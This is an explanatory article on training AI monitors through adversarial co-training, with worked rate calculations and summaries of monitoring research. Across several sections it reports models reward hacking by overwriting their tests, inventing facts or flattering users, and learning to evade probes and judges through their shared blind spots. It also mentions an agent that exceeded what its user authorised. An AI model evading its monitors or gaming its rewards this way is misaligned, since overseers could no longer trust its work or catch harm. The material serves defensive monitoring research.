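# Training Monitor Models Against Attackers That Learn to Evade Them

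## Monitors, attack policies and the terms used to score them

Adversarial co-training is a method for making AI monitors harder to evade. A monitor is a model that reads what an AI agent has done and flags harmful behaviour. In co-training, a second model, the attacker, practises doing harm without being flagged. The monitor then trains on the attacks it missed, and the two steps repeat.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or opens web pages, reads the results and picks its next step, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its trajectory is the record of its actions and outputs on one task. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt that tells it what to look for. The model reads the trajectory,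 writes out some reasoning and returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The monitor flags every trajectory that scores above a threshold chosen by whoever runs it. A flag may block the agent's next action, send the finished trajectory to a human reviewer, or mark it for later study. When Storf and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a score, their monitors did significantly worse at low false alarm rates.

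Their monitors see the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results. They do not see the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, because that text does not always match what drives the agent's behaviour and future agents may not write it out. Some other monitors read the chain of thought, and others are probes, small classifiers that read the numerical activity inside the agent's network.

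### Why the monitor is often the smaller model

A monitor has to read nearly everything the agent does, and nearly all of that is harmless, so it uses compute on every task but prevents harm on very few. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company handles this in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command, and they accepted 93% of the requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a monitor handles the approvals instead. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, while the larger Opus models often do the coding. File reads and edits inside the project skip the monitor. For other actions, the monitor first produces a single word, "block" or "allow", and only a "block" triggers a second, slower pass with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast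 pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the slow pass reduced that to 0.4%.

Anthropic also monitors its own agents this way. Auto mode is the default for all Claude Code use inside the company, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In one internal session, the monitor stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand server containers and deleting training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In a study described on the same page, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the monitor caught 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and the figures come from the company that sells the product.

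Trust is another reason to prefer a smaller model. A monitor with hidden aims would be useless, and developers tend to have better grounds for trusting a weaker model than their newest and strongest one. But *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* points out that the monitor also has to be capable enough to follow what it is watching. A wider gap in size makes that harder. Many research monitors are not small. Storf and colleagues used GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are about as capable as the agents they monitored, so their results may overstate how well a cheaper monitor would do.

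### False alarms, detections and misses

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories it flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful trajectories it flags. The detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags every trajectory has a detection rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

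Suppose an agent produces 10,000 trajectories, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor has a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

A reviewer who opens all 108 or so flagged trajectories finds harm in 8 of them, about 7%. If a share p of trajectories is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that point to real harm is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Perfect detection would raise this share from 7% to only 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 80%, would raise it to about 44%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that when break-ins on computer networks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the software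 that looks for them. The same argument applies to agent monitors as long as harmful trajectories are rare.

To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The area under the curve, called the AUC or AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Most of the area lies at false-positive rates too high for practical use. Storf and colleagues therefore measure only the area below a 20% false-positive rate and rescale it to give the average detection rate over that range, so that guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. For their strongest monitors, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain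 Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and scale the axis so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

None of these areas under the curve depends on how common harmful trajectories are. Half of the trajectories in Storf and colleagues' test set are harmful, which is sensible for measuring a curve but doesn't give a good estimate of the reviewer's workload.

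An attacker needs a separate measure, the miss rate, which is the share of its attempts that do harm without being flagged. The denominator includes failed attempts, so the miss rate can be much lower than the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor overlooks. Storf and colleagues excluded about 49% of the trajectories in which they had told the agent to do harm, because the agent failed to do it. If 51 of 100 such attempts succeed and a monitor flags 80% of the successes, about 10 attempts do harm unflagged. The miss rate is then about 10%, although the monitor overlooks 20% of the harmful trajectories. A more competent attacker would raise the miss rate even if the monitor stayed the same.

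A monitor's error rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per trajectory, and Anthropic counts per action. If wrongful blocks occurred independently at the 0.4% rate, an agent taking 100 actions would meet at least one in about a third of its sessions. That is tolerable in Anthropic's setting because a blocked agent usually tries another way. The full two-pass monitor let through about nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few actions, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

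### How training changes a model

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an already trained model to make it more likely to give answers that someone has supplied. In the experiments of Martin and Roger, the model reads a trajectory and a question, such as whether the agent did anything dangerous, and answers with one token, "1" or "0". The training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 3.0 when it is 0.05, so confident errors produce the largest losses. The program then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over batches of 64 examples. After training, the probability of "1" relative to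 "0" serves as the suspicion score. The method requires labelled trajectories, so someone must already know which ones are harmful.

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score a model's outputs. The model attempts the same problem several times, each attempt earns a reward, and the training program makes attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Martin and Roger also trained monitors this way. The monitor reasons about a trajectory, gives a score from 0 to 100, and earns a reward of 1 if the score falls on the correct side of 50 and 0 if it does not. If six of eight attempts at a trajectory are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right answer is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below. If all eight earn the same reward, the program discards the group because it provides no training signal. They trained their strongest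 monitor with supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning suits an attacker particularly well because nobody can write down in advance the correct way to evade a given monitor, but it is easy to check whether an attempt did harm and whether the monitor flagged it. If the monitor catches every attempt in a group, however, they all earn the same reward, so comparing them doesn't show which came closest to succeeding.

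### Where the attacks come from

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. An attack policy is a model trained to complete a harmful task without the monitor flagging it. Not every study that pits a monitor against an attacker includes an attack policy, and these studies fall into three groups that are easy to confuse.

Many researchers simply prompt an ordinary model to attack. Storf and colleagues gave agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro an honest task, such as extracting error messages from log files, and a secret one, such as downloading and running a malicious script. They removed the secret instruction from the record that the monitor read. A prompted attacker can be clever, but its weights don't change, so being caught doesn't improve its later attacks. A high detection rate against it is therefore evidence only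 about the attacks the model produces without training to evade the monitor.

A developer can instead train a separate model solely to attack, and use the attacks that succeed. The clearest industrial example involves an agent rather than a monitor. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. According to the trade publication ITPro, OpenAI then retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. Co-training a monitor follows the same procedure, but the success rates do not transfer, because resisting a planted instruction and recognising harm in another agent's trajectory are different skills.

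The working agent itself can also become the attacker if a developer trains it for its job by reinforcement learning and subtracts reward whenever a monitor flags it. The agent then earns more reward from a harmful shortcut that the monitor misses than from one it catches, even though nobody asks it to evade the monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests that graded it. They ran each condition ten times. With straightforward penalties from a probe or from a much larger language model acting as judge, the model still ended up exploiting the loophole in most runs.

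With a separate attacker, the developer can delete the model and keep its attacks as training data. Here the evasion is in the same weights as the skills the developer wanted, so it is deployed with the agent. Wong and colleagues measured part of this evasion by comparing the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1, on the internal activity of the trained and original models. The trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average. They also built a better probe from examples of this particular loophole. It suppressed the cheating even in training runs that had supplied none of its examples, but the score still dropped by 0.32 in those runs. An agent can therefore behave well throughout training and still become harder for that probe to read. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model giving single answers without a chain of thought, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little indication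 of its size in a large agent working over hundreds of steps.

Co-training relies on the separate attacker, in the hope that a monitor trained on many evasions will catch those an agent might devise. Anthropic has reported something close to a single round of this, done mostly by people. Over two weeks Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it protects rather than by retraining it. On attacks that Apollo had kept back, the strengthened monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets together, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to this set of attacks and not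 to real traffic. The attacks Apollo kept back were new to Anthropic, but they came from the same team, and nobody had revised them to beat the strengthened monitor. A harder test would let an attacker start again against the finished monitor. That is the test that matters for co-training, because it would show whether retraining a monitor on one attacker's successes makes it reliable against attackers it was not trained on.

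## Accuracy on a fixed test set and accuracy against an attacker that adapts

A detection rate measured on a test set estimates the mean of 1 − q(x) over the harmful trajectories that someone happened to collect, where q(x) is the chance that the monitor misses trajectory x. An attacker that adapts generates its own attempts and repeats whatever earned reward, so its attempts drift towards trajectories where q(x) is high. The share of its attempts that do harm undetected is the mean of h(x)q(x) over those attempts, where h(x) is 1 if an attempt does harm and 0 if it fails. Training pushes this share towards the highest value that any policy in the attack class can reach. The test set gives a fair idea of how often a competent attacker will get through if q(x) is about the same everywhere, but it may give almost no idea if the misses are concentrated in certain kinds of trajectory.

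A test score can mislead even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, scored monitors on about 6,200 agent trajectories covering two kinds of misuse: a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, or a tool returns text with a planted instruction that the agent obeys. A monitor prompted to judge the intent behind the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 on the split-up jobs but 0.52, close to guessing, on the planted instructions. The same model, prompted to judge the agent's latest action, scored 0.95 and 0.99 respectively. Testing the intent monitor only on split-up jobs would have missed its failure on planted instructions.

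### How developers train monitors without an attacker

Most published work on training monitors uses a fixed set of labelled trajectories. Storf and colleagues wrote a short definition of scheming (an AI deceiving people about its actions while pursuing its own aims) and had language models generate 2,000 synthetic trajectories from it, half of them harmless. They used this data to choose monitors, then tested them on 7,500 trajectories from agents running real code in sandboxes. Trying 15 prompts on three models produced monitors with test-set scores of 0.853 and 0.866, on a scale where guessing scores 0.1.

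Further optimisation helped little. People and automatic optimisers revised the best prompts based on their errors, but only one of these attempts, a hand refinement on one of the two synthetic datasets, significantly improved the test score. The others left it flat or lowered it. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, didn't significantly beat the best of the 15 prompts either, though that pilot tried only one training configuration. The gap between synthetic and realistic data can't be the whole explanation, because a monitor that Storf and colleagues tuned on 1,000 trajectories from the test environments scored 0.81.

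Richer training examples seem to help more. In *Training Deliberative Monitors*, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write an innocent and a guilty reading of each trajectory before scoring it, and a second model filter out the poorly argued responses. They then distilled the rest into smaller open models using supervised fine-tuning on up to about 8,700 trajectories, and trained some of these models further with reinforcement learning. On six unfamiliar datasets, most of the improvement came from distillation. The best small monitor, with 27 billion parameters, outscored the model that wrote its training examples, although the strongest prompted models still did better at a higher price.

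Training a monitor on one task can improve it on related tasks. Martin and Roger trained a monitor only to recognise users seeking help with cyberattacks, and it gained 75% of the improvement in detecting dangerous agent actions that direct training on them would have given. But when they showed a trained monitor the familiar cyberattack conversations and asked whether the user was French, it still answered the earlier question about harm. It had learned a rule that fitted the training data but did not follow the instructions elsewhere, which a test set drawn from the same data would not have revealed.

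In all this work, the harmful examples stay the same whatever the monitor does. The scores are good evidence about agents that misbehave but have not learned what the monitor misses.

### The same monitors against a model that learns

Wong and colleagues measured what happens when the monitored model learns. Besides the programming problems where Qwen3-4B could overwrite its tests, they built two other settings. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. In the other, it writes short biographies under a reward that overvalues the number of facts, so it can score higher by inventing them. The ten runs of each condition differed only in their random seed, which mainly set the order of the training data. Each programming run lasted 400 steps of 256 answers, or about 100,000 attempts. The monitor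 stayed fixed throughout, so each run corresponds to half of a co-training round, with the working agent in place of a dedicated attacker. The next section covers the other half, retraining the monitor in response.

Before training, two of the language models that Wong and colleagues used as judges performed almost equally well on a programming test set. GLM 5.1 classified 85.2% of it correctly and Qwen3 235B classified 85.7%, and both caught 67% of the cheats. Wong and colleagues then used each judge to penalize a model during training. The model trained against GLM 5.1 went on to solve 19.4% of unseen problems honestly. The model trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, little better than before any training, and the latter had spent more of its training learning to cheat. GLM 5.1 is the more capable judge, and more capable judges were more robust across the four tested, but four are too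 few to establish a rule. Letting the judge reason before it scored helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1, so it was not a reliable remedy.

The evasion also worked on judges the model had not been trained against. In the first three seeds trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges, whose accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. With so few seeds, the uncertainty is wide, and the drop for GLM 5.1 could be anywhere from 12% to 48%.

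Part of a drop like this does not require evasion. A judge that catches 67% of cheats and clears nearly all honest answers loses accuracy when cheating becomes more common. That could explain a good part of GLM 5.1's drop, but it explains much less of the drop for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had caught 87% and 84% of cheats beforehand. The judges therefore probably share blind spots, and a developer who adds a second judge from another company should expect less protection than two independent monitors would give. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not have the same blind spots.

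The results for probes on biographies were similar. A probe trained to detect invented facts caught 68% of them in its own dataset, but only about 30% of the cheating biographies that emerged during training.

### Random errors and errors that an attacker can learn

Average accuracy doesn't show which inputs the monitor gets wrong, and an attacker's reward depends on which ones they are. In an invented example, an agent receives a reward of 2 for honest work, 10 for harm that the monitor misses, and −2 for harm that it flags. If the monitor flags a share d of the agent's harmful attempts, the average reward for harm is 10(1 − d) − 2d, or 10 − 12d, so honest work is the better choice when d is above two thirds.

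Now suppose there are ten kinds of attack, equally common in the test set and, at first, in the agent's attempts.

| Monitor | Detection rate on the test set | Payoff from harm at first | Payoff after the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of every kind, at random | 90% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Always misses one kind, catches the other nine | 90% | −0.8 | 10 |
| Misses 30% of every kind, at random | 70% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

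The monitors with a 90% detection rate look identical on the test set and to an agent that has just started training. If the misses are random, every kind of attack succeeds equally often, and the agent learns only that harm earns less than honest work. If the monitor has a fixed blind spot, one kind of attack earns 10 every time while the rest earn −2, and reinforcement learning makes that kind more frequent. Once it makes up more than a third of the harmful attempts, harm earns more on average than honest work. Harm never earns more than honest work against the monitor that catches only 70%, so that monitor is safer to train against than the one with the blind spot, despite its lower score.

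Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with artificial ones, which they built by flipping a random share of the true labels. The artificial monitors were 90%, 70% and 50% accurate, and their errors had no pattern for the model to find. Those at 90% and 70% matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving honest performance. On the programming problems, the real probe had been 76% accurate beforehand and the real judge 86%.

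The calculation from the invented example also works with their rewards. A successful cheat earned 3.5, and being flagged subtracted 3, so cheating against the 90% monitor earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 if it solved the problem, which happened about 35% of the time when cheating usually began to rise sharply. The monitor also wrongly flagged a tenth of honest attempts, so honesty earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average, more than cheating.

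At 70% accuracy the order reverses, and cheating has a value of 1.4 against 0.65 for honest work. The real judge should have deterred cheating better than the 70% monitor, because it caught about as many cheats and raised far fewer false alarms, which made cheating and honest work roughly equal in value, at 1.48 and 1.44. Yet it did no better. That result is hard to explain by accuracy alone, but it would make sense if the model had learned where the judge made mistakes.

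Nobody can deploy the artificial monitors, because they need the true answer to every case. Random errors also protect only against an attacker learning to evade the monitor. They are a poor defence where a single success would be a disaster, because an attacker that can keep trying after being caught will eventually get through. If a monitor misses 10% of attempts at random, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one miss.

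The payoff sum also shows that changing the monitor is only one way to reduce cheating. Wong and colleagues replaced hard programming problems with easier ones, which made honest attempts more profitable. Even without a monitor, this change reduced the share of runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%.

### When the penalty becomes the main lesson

Making a weak penalty larger reduced cheating in the programming runs, but when the monitor was a probe, it also increased the drift in the model's internal activity that lowers the probe's score. As the penalty comes to outweigh the reward for solving the problem, training mostly teaches the model how to lower the monitor's score.

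Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate when the model's rate of correct answers falls below half that of the untrained model and the model isn't cheating. Of their 670 runs, 12 were degenerate. Two of these used a reward that gave partial credit for each test passed, and the other ten used a monitor. The worst setting used a penalty proportional to the probe's score, at double the usual weight, and 40% of its runs degenerated. There the probe penalised even serious attempts at hard problems, so a worthless answer that it scored as harmless earned more than a serious but wrong one. Training therefore favoured worthless answers until the model produced little else. A developer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have counted these runs as successes.

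Another run looked better but may be more worrying, because the probe got worse at catching cheating and nothing in the model's answers would have shown it. The probe had a lower threshold than usual and at first flagged about 60% of all answers. The model never took up cheating, so every flag was a false alarm, and over 400 steps it learned to stop triggering them. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored examples of cheating from other runs. It caught 89% of them using the original model's internal activity, but only 48% using the trained model's. A probe's accuracy can therefore change during training even on a fixed set of texts, because training changes the internal activity that the probe reads.

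Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the drift in probe runs. It didn't prevent cheating, because the model could still exploit cases the probe had missed from the start. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to cheat in four of ten seeds. The labels marked only successful cheats on problems the model had failed to solve, so other answers that tampered with the tests stayed in the training data and were sometimes rewarded.

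Wong and colleagues got better results by combining these lessons. For the medical and biography settings, they lowered the thresholds, used easier problems, and either chose a stronger judge or dropped the answers a probe flagged. In the medical setting, this reduced cheating to the level of a model trained with no loophole to exploit. In the biography setting, the improved judge cut cheating by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. At its new, lower threshold, however, the medical probe flagged 48% of harmless answers in a test set. That rate is tolerable in training, where a false alarm wastes a little computing, but unworkable for a monitor whose flags go to human reviewers.

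All of these results are limited because they come from a small model giving single answers and because the researchers knew each loophole in advance. A large agent has more ways to vary its behaviour, but a mistake early in a long task may also be harder to hide.

### An adversary that could only edit the record

Pramod and colleagues report a contrary result. They asked a language model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, to disguise harmful trajectories that a monitor had already caught, 40 from each kind of misuse. The model could rewrite the agent's commentary and, for planted instructions, the text that carried the instruction, but not the agent's actions. It had up to five tries at each trajectory, and after each failure it was told where and why the monitor had flagged the last version. An attempt counted as a success only if the harm survived the editing and the monitor missed it in at least two of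 three readings.

Against the monitor that judged the intent of the conversation, the adversary succeeded on 5 of 40 planted instructions and 2 of 40 split-up jobs. Against the monitor that judged the agent's actions, it succeeded on 2 planted instructions and no split-up jobs. When that monitor's thresholds were set to allow false alarms on at most 10% of harmless trajectories, it succeeded on no planted instructions and 1 split-up job. Every success came in the first two tries, so more tries didn't help. The adversary failed mostly because it couldn't find words that hid what the agent had done. The harm survived in at least 87% of attempts, so ruined attacks don't explain most of the failures.

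Pramod and colleagues describe this as evidence about a constrained attack on a fixed corpus, and say it gives no estimate for a live adversary who can make the agent act differently. The adversary was also the model that had written the trajectories. One of the zero-success results depends on a threshold of 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so evading the monitor required an almost perfectly clean score at every step. The samples are also small, and no successes in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. They contrast their results with SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of 40 attacks in which the agent itself is the adversary and designs its actions to fit its cover. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 and set to a 1% false-positive rate missed 20 of them in all ten trials.

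The disagreement with Wong and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the attackers were so different. Their model controlled everything in its answers, and its weights were updated over some 100,000 attempts. The editing adversary had five tries per trajectory, couldn't change the actions and carried nothing over between trajectories. Its low evasion rate is a reason to build monitors that judge actions, since rewording alone rarely evaded them. But an attack policy in co-training chooses its own actions and learns from every attempt, so the programming experiment is the closer guide to what such a monitor will face. Only a test against a fresh attacker can show how much of the monitor's measured accuracy remains.

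## The co-training loop, step by step

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a model learned against a fixed monitor. In co-training, the developer also retrains the monitor in each round. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, reserve the word "co-evolution" for systems in which both sides change and each puts pressure on the other. The safety examples in their survey mostly pit a model that writes manipulative prompts against a chat model that learns to refuse them, which is a different skill from monitoring.

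### The objective and each side's reward

Let A be an attack policy and M a monitor together with its threshold. As before, h(x) is 1 for a harmful trajectory and 0 otherwise, and q(x) is the chance that the monitor misses it. The miss rate, miss(A, M), is the average of h(x)q(x) over the trajectories that A produces, and false(M) is the monitor's false-positive rate. The developer wants the monitor that solves

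min over M of [ max over A of miss(A, M) ], subject to false(M) ≤ α

where A ranges over the attack class (the set of attack policies under consideration) and α is the ceiling on the false-positive rate, say 0.01. The brackets fix the order of play. The developer commits to a monitor, the attacker replies with its best response, meaning the policy that does best against that fixed monitor, and the developer picks the monitor for which this reply does the least damage. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium.

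The loop only approximates this. Training the attacker finds a good attack against the current monitor, but not necessarily the best one. Retraining the monitor lowers its miss rate on attacks already collected, not on those the attacker will learn to use against the new monitor.

A flag is all or nothing, so both sides often train on p(x), the monitor's estimate of the probability that x is harmful. A typical reward for the attacker is

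r(x) = h(x)(1 − p(x)) − β log( A(x) / A₀(x) )

Here A(x) is the probability that the current attacker gives to its outputs in x, A₀(x) is the probability that the same model gave them before attack training, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term penalizes drift away from the original model, which discourages nonsense strings that happen to score low. The average of the logarithm over the attacker's trajectories is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

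The monitor minimises the logarithmic loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, averaged separately over harmful and harmless trajectories:

L = −(average of log p(x) over harmful attacks) − w · (average of log(1 − p(x)) over harmless trajectories)

The weight w sets how much false alarms count relative to misses. The ceiling α doesn't appear in the loss, so the developer enforces it afterwards by moving the threshold. Because the threshold is applied outside the loss, the attacker's reward and the monitor's loss are not exact opposites. For example, if retraining raises p(x) for some attack from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss on it falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but the attack still gets through if the threshold is 0.5.

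*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang et al., 2025) removes this mismatch by training both sides on the same quantity. The defender is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and the attacker is a generator that rewrites labelled examples until the classifier gets them wrong. If c is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the classifier minimises −log c and the generator maximises −log c minus the KL penalty. The generator's best response can be written exactly as the original model's probability for each text, multiplied by c^(−1/β) and rescaled. With β = 1, a text on which c is 0.1 becomes ten times as likely relative to a text that the classifier gets right with certainty. With β = 0.5, it becomes a hundred times as likely. A small β makes the attacker concentrate on the texts the classifier gets most wrong, while a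 large β keeps it close to the original model.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They also prove that, for a suitable β, the alternating updates converge to it at a steady rate. The proof assumes that each side can choose any probability distribution, whereas real training adjusts a network's weights on limited data. Their own program also departs from the proof, for instance by adding only misclassified texts to the training set. The theorem is therefore a reason to hope that a loop will settle, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will. Their finished classifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, outscored an 8-billion-parameter guardrail on average over six English test sets. Those sets are fixed, so the comparison doesn't measure resistance to a new attacker.

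### One round as an algorithm

Given a ceiling α, a monitor and an attacker, one round goes as follows.

1. Freeze the monitor's weights and threshold.
2. Train the attacker against the frozen monitor by reinforcement learning, for a fixed number of steps or until its miss rate stops rising.
3. Collect new attempts from the trained attacker and check which ones did harm, regardless of the monitor's verdict. The same check has to run during step 2, because the reward depends on h(x).
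4. Label the harmful attempts as harmful, and decide what to do with the failed ones.
5. Mix them with harmless trajectories, including some that resemble the attacks.
6. Retrain the monitor on the mixture.
7. Run the retrained monitor on harmless trajectories kept out of its training, and set the lowest threshold at which it flags no more than a share α of them.

The numbers in this example are invented. The ceiling is 1%, and the attacker's miss rate before the round is 4%. After training against the frozen monitor, the attacker makes 2,000 new attempts.

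| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did harm | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Failed to do harm | 100 | 700 | 800 |

The miss rate is now 720 out of 2,000, or 36%. The developer mixes the 1,200 harmful attempts with 12,000 harmless trajectories, retrains the monitor and tests it on 5,000 other harmless trajectories. At the old threshold of 0.50, it flags 150 of them, or 3%, because training on so many attacks has raised its scores overall. The developer raises the threshold to 0.71, where it flags 50, or 1%. The same attacker then makes another 2,000 attempts, of which 1,200 again do harm. The monitor misses 180 of these at the new threshold, but would have missed only 60 at the old one. The ceiling on false alarms therefore raises the miss rate from 3% to 9%.

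That 9% miss rate was measured before the attacker had adapted to the new monitor, and almost any loop would look successful if measured at that point. Suppose the attacker trains again in the next round and raises the miss rate to 25%. The progress from retraining the monitor is then the drop from 36% to 25%, because both figures were measured after the attacker had time to adapt.

Resetting the threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. If the monitor flags 50 of 5,000 harmless trajectories, its actual false-positive rate could be roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. If the ceiling were 0.1%, it would flag only five of them, and the actual rate could be about 0.03% to 0.23%.

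### What the harm check and the ceiling prevent

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of harmful trajectories and 1% of harmless ones, and the attacker gets a reward of 1 whenever it avoids a flag. Its average reward is then 0.2 for harmful trajectories and 0.99 for harmless ones, so it learns to stop attacking. Multiplying the reward by h(x) reduces the reward for harmless trajectories to zero. Training the monitor requires the same check for harm. In the invented round, the monitor left 1,420 attempts unflagged, and 700 of them did no harm. A developer who labelled every unflagged attempt as a successful attack would mislabel 49% of them.

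Both problems arose in BugLab, an early version of the loop. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) co-trained a selector that inserts small bugs into Python functions and a detector that finds and repairs them. The selector picks from a list of possible edits, such as using the wrong variable or reversing a comparison, and even a short function can have 63 of them. Ideally the detector would train on the edit that gives it the highest loss, but trying every edit on every function takes too much compute, so the selector learns to predict which edits will be hard. It proposes five edits per function, the detector trains on the results alongside the original, and the selector then trains to favour whichever edit the detector handled worst.

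The detector trained with the learned selector located and repaired 24.2% of 2,374 real bugs, compared with 21.2% for a detector trained on randomly chosen edits. The two detectors performed about equally on randomly inserted bugs, at 69.6% and 69.4%, so the learned selector gave a small benefit on real bugs, which matter more.

BugLab counted every edit its selector made as a bug, but some edits didn't break the code. Changing a test from "equals −1" to "at most −1", for example, makes no difference when the value can never be lower than −1. The detector learned from such edits to make similar "repairs" to correct code. Allamanis and colleagues attribute some of its false alarms to this and conclude that the edits need to change what the program does.

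The training also set no limit on false alarms. On the repaired versions of the real bugs, the detector trained with the learned selector correctly reported no bug in 32.9% of cases, down from 47.5% with random edits. Allamanis and colleagues inspected 1,000 warnings that their best detector raised on popular packages and found that 19 pointed to real bugs. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how a detector ranks its cases and not on one threshold, nevertheless rose from 0.108 to 0.160. So the detector ranked suspicious code better but raised alarms too readily, which resetting the threshold can partly correct. These were small networks built for one task, and an agent's trajectory is much harder to judge than one function.

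*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to agent monitoring. Its guardrail approves or rejects each action that an agent proposes, while an attacker tampers with the requests and tool results that the agent reads. Both sides improve by rewriting a library of written instructions, without changing any weights. A program checks for harm by inspecting the simulated environment at the start and after each approved action that changes it. Harm counts even if the attacker later reverses it, but attempted calls and claims of success don't. Every harmful goal has a harmless counterpart in the same environment with the same tools, so the guardrail can't succeed just by recognizing the kind of action the agent takes. The guardrail is also scored on a separate stream of harmless tasks, because rejecting everything would otherwise look optimal. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes another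 guardrail for AI agents, which also pairs each risky training example with a harmless one that is easy to mistake for it.

The developer can run such a check during training because they chose the harmful goal and can inspect the whole environment, including parts the monitor will never see. But the check is only as good as the program that performs it, and the attacker trains against that program as much as against the monitor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of models that exploit flawed rewards, argues that when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. If this hypothesis about reward-based training in general applies to this loop, the attacker would specialise in behaviour the checker wrongly counts as harm, and the monitor would learn to flag that behaviour.

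### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to protect a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score answers. Developers use these scores as the reward when training a chat model, which can exploit the reward model's flaws to score well without answering well. The paper studied three such exploits in chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming programming tests instead of solving the problem.

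In the first stage, a Hacker searches for flaws in the frozen reward model while an Auditor learns to recognise the answers that exploit them. The Hacker starts as a copy of the chat model. Its reward is R(x) + 0.5 log g(x), minus a KL penalty, where R(x) is the reward model's score for answer x and g(x) is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine. The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that reads the reward model's internal activity, so it is a probe on a different model from the one it judges.

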